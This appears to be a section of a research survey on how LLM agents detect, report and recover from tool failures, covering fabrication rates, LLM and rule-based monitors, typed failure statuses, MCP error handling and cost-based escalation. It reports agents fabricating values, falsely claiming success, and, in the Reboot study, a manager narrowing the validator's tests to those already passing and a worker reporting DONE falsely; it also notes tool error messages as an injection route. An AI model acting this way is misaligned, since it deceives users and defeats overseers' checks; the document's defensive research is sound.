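DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar success rates, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. An operator who looked only at success rates would miss this difference.

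"Fabricated" covers both invented numbers and numbers calculated correctly from incomplete data. In one run, a truncated file read returned half of the rows, and the agent reported the sum of those rows, $32,000, as total revenue instead of $48,750.

Truncated data led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, more than any other fault. The true figure is probably higher, because in 84 runs the fault changed nothing, for instance when the result had only one row. When the system refused permission to read a file, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%, but they found the correct answer much less often than with truncated data (6.6% against 39.5%). One reason is that the test setup stopped agents from changing the file's permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed this, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on these faults rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, though a live system may restrict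 permissions deliberately.

A separate experiment gives a fairer comparison because it kept the tool and the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned.

| Tool's response | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Statement that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

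Here, agents fabricated more than twice as often with partial data as with a denial, and they found fewer correct answers. A denial probably led them to look for another route.

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion". The agent accepts bad data the first time a tool returns it and bases its answer on that data. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication.

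The evidence is against the rival explanation that agents make things up under pressure after many failed retries. Agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. This does not show that retrying protects against fabrication. Truncated data produces no visible failure to retry, so the runs most prone to fabrication tend to fall in the low-retry group.

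### Does reasoning help?

The two studies seem to disagree about reasoning. Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in one version that reasons at length before answering and one that does not. The reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They recovered about as often as the others. The difference in noticing was largest for Qwen3, which noticed faults 67.5% of the time with reasoning and 84.0% without.

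Kaynar and colleagues instead had the same four models act without writing out any reasoning. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. This suggests that reasoning gives an agent a chance to check a result before using it.

The different measures may explain the conflict. Kraishan's judge counted an agent as noticing a problem only if the agent mentioned it in writing. A reasoning model that changed its actions without mentioning the problem would be counted as having missed it, which would also fit the higher rate of changed actions. In any case, three pairs are too few to show what reasoning models do in general.

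### Do stronger models do better?

Kraishan tested only models from 2025 or earlier, none of which was its developer's strongest when the study appeared. Kaynar and colleagues included the newer DeepSeek-V4, but also two Llama models from 2024. The models in both studies are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks, and the corrupted results are meant to be obviously wrong, such as a negative price or a count of ten next to an empty list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of the tasks when the tools worked normally and 49.0% when a tool returned a temporary error. The model completed only 5.75% when a tool returned corrupted data once, even though repeating the call would have produced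 the correct result.

Among the six open models in the study, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points on fault-free tasks but only 4.9 points in recovery rate. These estimates are rough because they come from only six models by different developers, but getting better at ordinary tasks may do little to improve recovery.

Newer models do not necessarily report failures more truthfully either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In 36% of the runs, the agent claimed success, for example by confirming a refund that did not exist in the database. The share ranged from 13% to 79% across models. The runs failed for many reasons, not only faulty tools.

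Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the agent's actions had worked. Independent checking may discourage false claims, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

OpenAI also tests its newest models for honesty with users. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test with a broken search tool, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception".

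### Asking the agent to be careful

Kraishan tested a simple remedy, a line in the prompt telling both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. It made no measurable difference. The models noticed 60.6% of the wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to state a value they had not obtained from a tool. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but rose from 38% to 40% when the data was truncated. An agent that has not noticed the missing rows treats the data as complete, so the instruction does not change what it does.

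A prompt worked much better in ToolMaze. The prompt included a warning that tools might fail and a list of signs to look for, including missing fields, implausible values and wrong types. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success after a single corrupted result from 6.75% to 43.25%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%. The models were also stronger than Kraishan's, and the errors were easier to spot. A prompt can help an agent notice a negative price, but it gives the agent no way to tell that a believable price is 30% too high.

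### Training on recovery examples

Most training examples show tools that work. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) inserted failures into more than 50,000 examples of tool use and used GPT-5 to write suitable recoveries, such as retrying, switching tools, or stopping and reporting the problem. Four open models with between 8 and about 32 billion parameters were then fine-tuned on these examples. When an error occurs in use, the system also finds the most similar of 55 stored failures and applies its listed recovery action.

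After training, and with a lookup of stored examples, the Gemma-3-12B agent recovered from 89.7% of failures, up from 23.8%. Without the lookup, the trained agent recovered from 61.4%, so both the training and the stored examples helped. False claims of success fell from 71% of failures to 17%. The average task took 3.2 steps instead of 2.1, partly because the trained agent kept trying.

These results probably overstate the benefit in practice. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the models may have learned to behave in ways that GPT-5 rates highly. Many of the failures, such as timeouts and refused requests, came with explicit messages, so the results are weak evidence of how well agents notice data that is plausible but wrong. None of the four measures counts false alarms, and an agent trained on so many failures might treat working tools as broken.

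### A second model as monitor

Kaynar and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watch the agent. Once an error had appeared, the monitor reviewed each step and could send the agent advice. Before the agent submitted its answer, the system also ran up to four checks:

1. A program checked whether the main values in the answer appeared in any tool's output.
2. If the answer contained no value to check, the system asked the agent to restate it.
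3. For sums, averages and counts, a program recalculated the result from the data the agent had retrieved.
4. In the remaining cases, the monitor judged whether the answer addressed the original question.

If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Reviewing steps added an average of 6.4 model calls per run.

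The two Llama models improved the most, each gaining about 20 points in correct answers. Some of this gain may simply come from giving a weak model instructions written by a strong one. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of fabricated answers fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. If an honest failure counts as zero, the change is worthwhile when a fabricated answer does at least 0.83 times as much harm as a correct answer does good (5.7/6.9).

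The monitor helped little with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It intervened only after an error, and did not intervene at all in 224 of these 324 runs. The recalculation also used the same incomplete rows as the agent, so it reproduced the wrong total.

An early version asked the monitor whether the answer was fabricated. The monitor rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. Advani found a similar weakness in LLM judges that read transcripts of customer-service runs. Given one false claim of success and one real success, the best judge told them apart at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 83% on new tasks, but it needed labelled examples from the same kind of system.

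### Outcome monitors

An outcome monitor checks each tool result as it arrives, without calling a model. In *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026), a program learns rules from normal runs, for example that a price is always positive or that the flight number in a result matches the one in the request. If a result breaks a rule, the monitor passes it to the agent with a note that names the problem and lists other tools to try. The agent can ignore the note.

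On 80 ToolMaze tasks with corrupted results, four DeepSeek and Qwen models completed 10.9% of the tasks without the monitor and 28.1% with it. The agents had ToolMaze's warning prompt in both cases. On 50 retail tasks, the monitor raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate from 12% to 40% when an order had an impossible status. It made no difference when an order's payments did not add up, because the agent usually completed those tasks without it.

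The list of other tools seems to account for the gain. In a follow-up, agents completed 29 of 114 runs with no warning, 30 with a warning alone and 43 with a warning and the list. This fits Kraishan's finding that noticing a problem is not enough to recover from it.

The rules also miss many realistic errors. The monitor caught about 46% of faults modelled on incidents in a production system. It caught none of the 16 truncated results across DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro. Truncation was also the fault that most often led to fabrication in the study by Kaynar and colleagues, and their monitor usually missed it too.

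False alarms are rare for any single result but add up over a task. The monitor wrongly flagged 1.39% of normal results, which gives about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm in ten calls. In a test without faults, 14 of 114 runs had a false alarm. Agents completed 74 runs with the monitor and 74 without it, though five runs succeeded only with it and five only without it.

Whether the monitor pays off depends on how common silent faults are. If a share π of tasks has such a fault, the overall change in the success rate is

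π × (gain on faulty tasks) − (1 − π) × (loss on normal tasks)

The best estimates are that the monitor gains 17.2 points on tasks with a silent fault and loses nothing on tasks without one, so it would help at any fault rate. But the data are also compatible with a gain of only 11.25 points and a loss of 5.26 points. The monitor would then help only if more than 32% of tasks had a silent fault, a fault rate few operators would tolerate. Panthi and Abdelfattah therefore advise operators to measure both the fault rate and the false-alarm rate on their own systems before relying on the monitor.

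## What should a component report when it cannot finish?

What a component reports affects what happens after a failure. Kaynar and colleagues found this when they compared partial data with a statement that data was unavailable. Many components describe failures only in free text, so the controller has to infer what went wrong and what it can safely do next.

Suppose the assistant's code executor has to add up a shop's sales and email the total to the owner. The mail server never confirms the email, and the executor returns "Something went wrong while sending the report. Please try again." If the controller tries again, the owner may receive two emails. A typed failure state describes the same event in named fields with fixed meanings:

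```
{
  "status": "BLOCKED",
  "cause": "email_timeout",
  "evidence": "Read 900 of 900 rows. Mail server did not confirm.",
  "side_effects": "email to owner: unknown",
  "retry_safe": false
}
```

BLOCKED means the executor has stopped and needs help. The cause distinguishes a slow mail server, which may recover, from a wrong address, which someone has to correct. The controller can check the evidence, which shows that only the email is in doubt. The last two fields indicate that the email may already have gone out.

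After a failure, it is hard to tell whether an action took effect. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied agents whose actions timed out or returned a server error. When the agents could immediately look up what had happened, frontier models told to act exactly once duplicated 0.5% of the actions. When the first request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. Similarly, checking the sent folder won't reveal an email that is still in a queue.

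A component can make retries safer by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that lets it recognise and ignore repeated requests. Offering such a key for every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%.

### What typed fields add for a language model

In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested whether a controller built on an LLM, which can read free text, still needs typed fields. They used 50 short text-adventure games. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a program ran it and rejected invalid commands. The model had four attempts per game. The table shows how many games each model won with different kinds of feedback.

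| Feedback after a rejected plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 | 8 |
| Position and rejected command, in JSON | 18 | 9 |
| Position, rejected command and valid alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| Position, rejected command and valid alternatives, in JSON | 36 | 29 |

Most of the difference came from giving the models the valid alternatives, and they did about equally well with prose and JSON. Extra attempts did not make up for missing information. On a subset of 15 games, models given only the error message won no more games with eight attempts than with four.

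Typed fields are more useful than free text to ordinary software. A program can refuse to repeat any call marked unsafe to retry, or count how often a component reports BLOCKED. With free text, it would need an LLM to interpret each message, and the LLM might misread it.

### Error flags in tool protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting LLMs to tools, has a flag for failure but no general fields for the cause or for whether a retry is safe. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines two kinds of error. A protocol error has a numeric code and covers problems such as a request for a tool that does not exist. A tool execution error covers problems such as a departure date in the past, and is returned as an ordinary result with the flag `isError` set to true and a text explanation.

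The distinction affects whether the model can correct its mistake. The client, the software that calls the tool, should pass tool execution errors to the model but may withhold protocol errors. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for developers, says that a protocol error never reaches the model. A change to the standard, Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, reclassified invalid inputs as tool execution errors so that models would receive them.

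MCP also has a more specific state, `input_required`, for the common case where a tool needs more information. The tool can return it with a list of what is missing, such as a username, and the client can then repeat the call with the answer.

In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) examined how much a program can learn from the result of a failed call. Mehan provoked 21 failures on ten servers, mostly by requesting tools that did not exist or sending invalid values. The table shows how many of the failures returned each piece of information.

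| Information | In typed fields | In typed fields or text |
|---|---|---|
| The call failed | 18 | 21 |
| The general kind of response needed | 8 | 19 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| What needs repair | 0 | 18 |
| A complete corrected request | 0 | 0 |
| Whether and when a retry is safe | 0 | 0 |

Only the text of three failures distinguished them from successes. Another eight shared one numeric code, which covered both unknown tools and invalid arguments, so a program could tell that the request was wrong but not which part.

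The sample is small, and Mehan avoided provoking timeouts, rate limits or half-finished actions, where information about retries matters most. Real servers might include that information in their text in those cases, but the typed fields would not contain it because the standard has no general field for it. Other protocols show that such fields are practical. HTTP has a header for how long to wait before retrying, and gRPC, which connects programs over a network, combines fixed status codes with separate retry rules.

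### Five statuses in a C-to-Rust translator

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, a system that uses typed states to manage LLM agents that work for days. Reboot translates interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language, from C to safe Rust. Interpreters written in C often have memory errors that attackers can exploit, and safe Rust prevents most of them.

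Reboot strips the C program down to a minimal version, translates that version into Rust, and then restores the features in steps. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, the minimal version can only print text. At each step, a translator agent writes the Rust code and a manager agent decides which agent works next. A validator runs the tests and looks for cheating, such as skipped tests. A reviewer checks the code's quality and confirms that it has no unsafe blocks, which bypass some of Rust's protections.

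After each attempt, the worker's status is one of five:

- **DONE:** it has met the objective.
- **MORE_WORK:** it has not met the objective yet.
- **BLOCKED:** it cannot continue.
- **INFEASIBLE:** nobody can meet the objective as stated.
- **ERROR:** it has crashed or produced unreadable output.

A status may be false, and a worker may repeat it without making progress. The system handles these cases as follows.

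| Status | If it is true | If it is false | If it recurs without progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DONE | Checks pass and work moves on | Checks fail and the manager sends the worker back with advice | Escalate |
| MORE_WORK | The worker continues | The manager suggests another step | Suggest another step or escalate |
| BLOCKED | The manager suggests a next step | The manager suggests a next step | Suggest another step or escalate |
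| INFEASIBLE | Escalate | Escalate | – |
| ERROR | Resume or restart the worker, or escalate | – | – |

The manager has to check whether the work is done, but not whether a worker is really blocked, because it suggests a next step either way. For MORE_WORK, it checks for progress between attempts and usually escalates after five to ten rounds without any.

A separate program rejects any attempt by the manager to start the code review before validation or the final clean-up before the review.

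Reboot added regular expressions to mujs without human help. After its first attempt passed 122 of 168 tests, the translator reported MORE_WORK, and the manager let it continue because the number of passing tests was rising. After several more attempts, the translator passed all 168 tests and reported DONE. The validator confirmed this, but the reviewer found 11 compiler warnings, so the manager sent the code back once more.

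In another translation, a worker reported that removing all the unsafe code from picoc, an interpreter for a subset of C, was infeasible. A person disagreed and suggested another approach. The worker then repeatedly reported DONE while unsafe blocks remained, until the manager detected the loop and escalated.

Wang and colleagues translated six interpreters of about 6,000 to 23,000 lines. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780. All six translations passed every test that the system had during the work, but they passed only 62% to 92% of separate tests that it had never seen, or about three-quarters overall.

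The managers escalated 125 times. Another agent resolved 96 of these cases, which included temporary API errors and badly formatted output. The other 29 went to a person, who spent about five minutes on each. In 17 of these, the person clarified the task or the workflow, which means many of the escalations made up for unclear instructions. Six involved correcting agents that had gone off track, three were technical problems such as timeouts, and only three required a design decision.

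These results show that a system with typed states can run for days with little supervision. How much the states contribute is unclear, because the team's main comparison kept the statuses and checks in both versions and removed the step-by-step restoration of features from one. Each result also comes from a single run, in which one of the researchers answered the escalations.

### A state table for the assistant

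The assistant can use the same five statuses, plus one for work that a component could do but should not decide on alone. The table below applies them to adding up the shop's sales and emailing the total.

| Status | Example | Who decides next | Allowed moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| DONE | The executor has sent the total | An independent check | Accept the result, or return it to the controller with the reason for rejection |
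| MORE_WORK | The executor has read 600 of 900 rows | The controller | Continue if the count is rising; otherwise change the instructions or the component |
| BLOCKED | The database password has expired | The controller | Supply what is missing, try another component, or ask the user |
| INFEASIBLE | The shop kept no records for March | The user | Change the task, provide another source, or stop |
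| ABSTAINED | The address belongs to someone outside the company | A person with authority over the data | Approve, change or refuse the email |
| ERROR | The program crashes | The controller | Check for side effects, then restart if safe or escalate |

The table also needs a return-to-controller rule, which specifies when the executor must stop and hand the decision back. It should do so when it needs a permission it does not have, reaches its time or cost limit, or could finish only by changing the task. For example, if the task is to total a year's records and March is missing, the executor should not add up the other eleven months and report DONE.

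*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a similar rule. Its design separates a control layer, which authorises work, from a runtime layer, which carries it out. The runtime layer must return to the control layer before it expands its authority, drops an obligation or redefines success. Each failure record must state whether a retry is safe, whether the system has to compensate for an action already taken, and whether a person must review the case.

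AOS defines 13 states for a task and lists the permitted moves between them. A task can reach COMPLETED only from VERIFYING, so a worker's report of DONE would start a check rather than end the task. From VERIFYING, the task can also move to RETRYING, FALLBACK or ESCALATED, or end as FAILED or TERMINATED. TERMINATED means that a policy or someone with authority deliberately stopped the work.

AOS states describe where a task stands, whereas Reboot's statuses describe what the worker reports, so BLOCKED has no exact equivalent in AOS. The control layer would have to choose between a retry, another provider and a person. AOS is also only a specification, and Sharma and Shah note that they present no large-scale empirical evaluation.

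Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026) divide the work similarly in EMERGE-Policy, a system for controlling robots. When a subordinate agent detects a failure, it reports the evidence, the type of failure, what has changed in the scene and, if possible, the likely cause. Only the main agent decides whether to retry, attempt a local repair or revise the plan. If a robot has dropped a cup, the main agent needs to know where the cup is now, because repeating the original grasp would miss it.

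The ABSTAINED status resembles a feature of a draft protocol for work shared by people and agents. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) requires systems to distinguish a deliberate decision not to decide from silence, a timeout, a failure or low confidence. CHAP is also a specification, although it comes with two working implementations. Claude's API similarly marks a refusal separately from an ordinary answer. Without such distinctions, a controller might treat an abstention as a fault and pass the request to a less careful component.

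### The same error, delivered differently

Even a clear report may not lead to the right action. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested whether it matters where an error appears in the conversation. They used 13 open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters and three kinds of error:

- **A temporary failure**, after which the model should repeat the call.
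- **A correctable mistake**, such as an empty value, after which it should change the call.
- **A permanent barrier**, such as a missing permission, after which it should stop and inform the user.

In the first study, each model handled 60 invented scenarios with every kind of error and four ways of reporting it. When the error appeared in the tool's result, as it usually does, five of the first six models retried the call after a temporary failure at most 37% of the time. The same five almost always responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors when a note in the user's message described the failure.

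This form of delivery removed the failed call from the conversation, which caused a different problem. After a permanent error, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools in all 60 cases, even when the note ended with an instruction not to call any again. When the researchers instead put a new user message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

The second study compared the two positions using identical notes, each of which described the failure and included a sentence on what to do about it. The results therefore show how well models follow advice, not whether they can diagnose an error themselves. After permanent errors, Llama-3.3-70B stopped 95% of the time when the error was left in the tool's result, 2% when the failed call was removed, and 100% when the call was kept and the note was in a new user message.

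Keeping the failed call and adding a new message gave the best overall result, but without the two Llama models that had this stopping problem, its average advantage over removing the call was close to zero. On errors inserted into real coding sessions, adding the new message raised the rate of correct actions by 34 percentage points over leaving the error in the tool's result. It also beat removing the failed call by 12 points for one model and 4 for another. Only the 12-point difference was statistically significant, and it was sensitive to how the researchers counted correct actions.

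In the third study, Woo and colleagues built this form of delivery into the software that runs the models. The software had to recognise errors and classify them from their text. On ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors, it raised the success rate by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks, possibly because success on those tasks depends on the final state after many steps, while the software changes only the step after an error.

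A comparison system that knew the exact kind of each error scored another 16.8 and 18.5 points higher on ToolMaze. It put its advice in the tool's result, which had been the weaker position in the earlier studies. The software that relied on text gave correct advice for only 29.8% of the explicit errors and no advice for 66.3%. The two systems differed in more than one way, but the result suggests that a component can help a great deal by naming the cause of its failure.

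In a small test, a data service refused a coding agent access. Without the new form of delivery, the agent wrote a file of made-up results in 5 of 12 runs. With it, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote such a file.

The method's advice to repeat a call after a temporary failure is unsafe if the first call may have taken effect, as with the email to the shop's owner. The method also moves text from a tool into a user message, which models tend to treat as more authoritative than tool output. An attacker who controlled the tool could exploit this by putting instructions in an error message.

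### When the report itself is false

A component that gets its result wrong may also report the wrong status. In Advani's study, customer-service agents claimed success after failing. In Li's experiments, agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action. A controller that trusted a typed status without checking it would repeat these errors.

The main safeguard is to have something other than the component check the status it reports. Reboot does this with its validator and reviewer. Likewise, in Ray and Goyal's test system, only external checks can accept a piece of work. DONE is the most important status to check, because a false DONE lets bad work through. A false BLOCKED usually causes only delay and some unnecessary help. INFEASIBLE is harder to check because failing to find a solution does not prove that none exists, which is a good reason to involve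 a person.

The client also needs to check a component's report that a retry is safe. Mehan recommends that the client compare such reports with its own records and permissions, and stop if it receives an error code it does not recognize. For a payment, the client could require an idempotency key regardless of what the component reports.

Independent checks catch only the errors they test for. Reboot's translations passed every test available during the work but failed about a quarter of the hidden tests. In a small programming experiment by Ray and Goyal, all 15 first answers passed the visible check, but one failed the full set of tests. The system had already accepted that answer, so it never asked the model to correct it.

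The checker can also make mistakes. In one Reboot run, a validator removed 21 tests that it should have updated, and a person had to step in. A second LLM used as the checker may repeat the worker's mistakes, particularly if both use the same model, as Reboot's agents did. Compilers and fixed test suites are less likely to do so, provided that the agents cannot alter them.

The most serious failure came when Wang and colleagues tried to translate their largest program, the Python interpreter pocketpy, without restoring its features step by step. The translator first called the original C program instead of translating it. The system caught this workaround, and the manager later declared the task too complex and stopped.

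The team then removed the manager's option to give up and tried again. This time, the manager limited the validator and reviewer to the tests that already passed. The program that enforced the order of the work allowed this because every check took place in the right order. A second manager, started afresh to double-check the result, imposed the same limit. The translation passed only 50 of the 83 tests.

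An operator could guard against this by setting the validator's instructions and list of tests in software that the manager cannot change. The change in the manager's behavior also suggests that removing an honest way to report failure can encourage false reports of success, but two attempts at one program are weak evidence for a general rule.

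## When should a controller retry, escalate or stop?

After a component returns a result, the controller can accept it, call the same component again, pass the work to a stronger model or a person, or stop. Each option has a cost and a chance of success, so the controller can compare them much as a router compares models. But it now has the first result as evidence, and it can't recover the cost of the first call.

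### The escalation rule

The simplest case is a cascade with a small and a strong model. The small model has just answered a request. Let p be the chance that its answer is correct and q the chance that the strong model would answer correctly, both given the request and the first answer. Let c be the cost of calling the strong model. Keeping the answer has an expected utility of p, and escalating has one of q − λc. The cost of the first call is the same either way and cancels out. The controller should therefore escalate when

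q − p > λc

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that a rule of this form is optimal for two classifiers. They started by capping the share of requests that may reach the second model, and showed that this is equivalent to adding a penalty for each escalation.

Suppose the small model costs 1 unit and answers 70% of requests correctly. A free checker accepts 95% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The strong model costs 10 units. It solves 98% of the requests that the small model solves and 70% of those it misses. Out of 1,000 requests:

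| Small model's answer | Checker | Requests | Strong model would solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | 665 | 651.7 |
| Right | Rejects | 35 | 34.3 |
| Wrong | Accepts | 90 | 63 |
| Wrong | Rejects | 210 | 147 |

The cascade keeps the 665 correct answers that the checker accepts and gains 34.3 + 147 from the strong model, for an accuracy of 84.6%. It escalates 245 requests, so the average cost per request is 1 + 0.245 × 10 = 3.45. Sending every request to the strong model would give 89.6% accuracy at a cost of 10 per request.

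The strong model solves 89.6% of all requests but only 74% of the escalated ones, because most of those are hard for the small model. Using the 89.6% rate for escalated requests would therefore overestimate the cascade's accuracy, predicting 665 + 0.896 × 245 correct answers out of 1,000, or about 88.5%.

The rule gives a different limit on λ for each of the checker's verdicts. When the checker rejects an answer, p is 14% and q is 74%, so escalating is worthwhile if λ is below about 0.06. When it accepts an answer, p is 88% and q is 95%, and the limit falls to 0.0066. At λ = 0.01, following the checker is the best policy. If λ is below about 0.0076, it is better to skip the small model and call the strong one every time.

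Of the 154 wrong answers that remain, 90 are mistakes that the checker accepted. A perfect checker would raise accuracy to 91% at a cost of 4. That is more accurate than the strong model alone, because the cascade would keep the 14 right answers that the strong model would have got wrong.

### Why doubt about the first answer is not enough

Many cascades escalate whenever the small model's chance of being right (p) is low, and ignore the strong model's chance (q). Suppose p is 30% on each of two requests, and q is 90% on the first and 35% on the second. Escalating raises the chance of a right answer by 60 percentage points on the first request and 5 on the second, but a rule based only on p would escalate both or neither.

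Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that the simpler rule is good enough when ranking requests by p gives the same order as ranking them by the gain from escalating. The two orders match if the second model is equally reliable on every request. They can differ if the second model is a specialist, if some labels are wrong, or if the requests have changed since training.

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested the same point on language models, using five benchmarks, eight models and nine ways of scoring answers. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing three to five models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

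Bouchard then simulated scores that ranked a right answer above a wrong one 90% of the time, compared with 63% to 80% for the real scores. When the simulated scores reflected only whether the current model was right, adding a third model gained between 0.44 and 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. The gain disappeared when equally accurate scores also reflected how hard a request was for every model, because such scores lead the system to escalate many requests that the later models also get wrong. In the most extreme version, they did worse than escalating at random on competition mathematics.

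One remedy is to train the checker to predict the gain, q − p, instead of p. Bouchard did this with a checker that reads the request and the answer. This change raised the benefit of a two-model cascade on four benchmarks, for example from 4.7 to 7.3 points on programming problems, and made no real difference on the fifth. A simple average over the model's own word probabilities, which needs no extra computation, was about as good or better on three of the five.

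### Stated confidence and agreement between samples

The easiest signal to get is the model's own report of how sure it is. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for this in three ways. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, picked one of five phrases, or chose between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The three measures correlated weakly at best, with rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.25. The models gave a number of 90 or higher in 87% of responses, but they passed on 27% of those same questions when a wrong answer would lose them points.

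*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the same tendency in models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, whose stated confidence is near the maximum over 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right. The stated confidence of much larger models may be more accurate, but an operator should test this with the exact prompt the system will use.

Agreement between repeated answers is usually more informative than the model's stated confidence. To measure it, the system asks the same model the same question several times and checks how often the answers match. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every signal, agreement separated right from wrong answers about twice as well as stated confidence did. Stated confidence had a lower calibration error (0.037 against 0.070), but only because its rescaled values stayed close to the average accuracy.

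A model can also repeat the same mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. When GPT-4.1 answered a science question 50 times, at least 40 of the answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases. Different models also chose the same wrong options more often than expected by chance, so asking a second model does not fully solve the problem.

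Sampling costs money on every request, including those the system never escalates. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, worked out when it pays. If a cascade draws k samples from the small model, escalates a share r of requests, and pays γ times as much for the strong model, it is cheaper than always calling the strong model only if

γ > k / (1 − r)

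One study tested a cascade of two Gemma models on school mathematics problems. The larger model cost about 12 times as much as the smaller one. With ten samples from the small model, the cascade reached 52.8% accuracy at a cost of 16.7 units per request, compared with 48.4% at 12 units for the large model alone. With five samples, it reached 52.0% at 11.6 units. Part of the cascade's accuracy came from taking the majority answer among the small model's samples.

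The team also found that a signal that predicts errors well may measure only how difficult the question is. On synthetic arithmetic, agreement predicted the small model's errors well, but so did a simple program that counted the digits and operations in the question. On the school problems, agreement did much better than a measure of difficulty taken from the worked solutions. Comparing a signal with such a baseline takes little effort and can save an operator from paying for ten samples that add no useful information.

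### Probes of internal activity

A probe estimates a model's chance of success from its internal activity after the model has read the request but before it writes anything. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a separate linear probe for each model. Each probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of its model. The router then applied the usual utility formula to these estimates, with costs rescaled from 0 to 1. The table shows results on 5,000 mathematics problems, where each model answered each problem five times and its majority answer counted.

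| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.4% | $18.43 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Random choice | 88.9% | $15.43 |
| Probe router, λ = 0 | 93.0% | $28.37 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.4 | 90.9% | $8.29 |
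| Probe router, λ = 1 | 89.0% | $5.34 |
| Oracle | 95.7% | $6.37 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the router matched the best single model at about 70% lower cost. In that comparison, the router was 92.1% accurate and cost $12.56, including the cost of having every model read the request. But the best single model used high reasoning, which is a poor baseline because it costs more than three times as much as medium reasoning and is only 0.6 points more accurate. Compared with medium reasoning, the router at λ = 0.2 was 0.3 points more accurate and 12% cheaper.

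The savings varied on other problems. On a competition with 30 questions, the router matched the best model's score of 93.3% and cost about a third less. On school mathematics, always calling Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 94.5% for $0.43, while the router scored 94.6% for $0.55.

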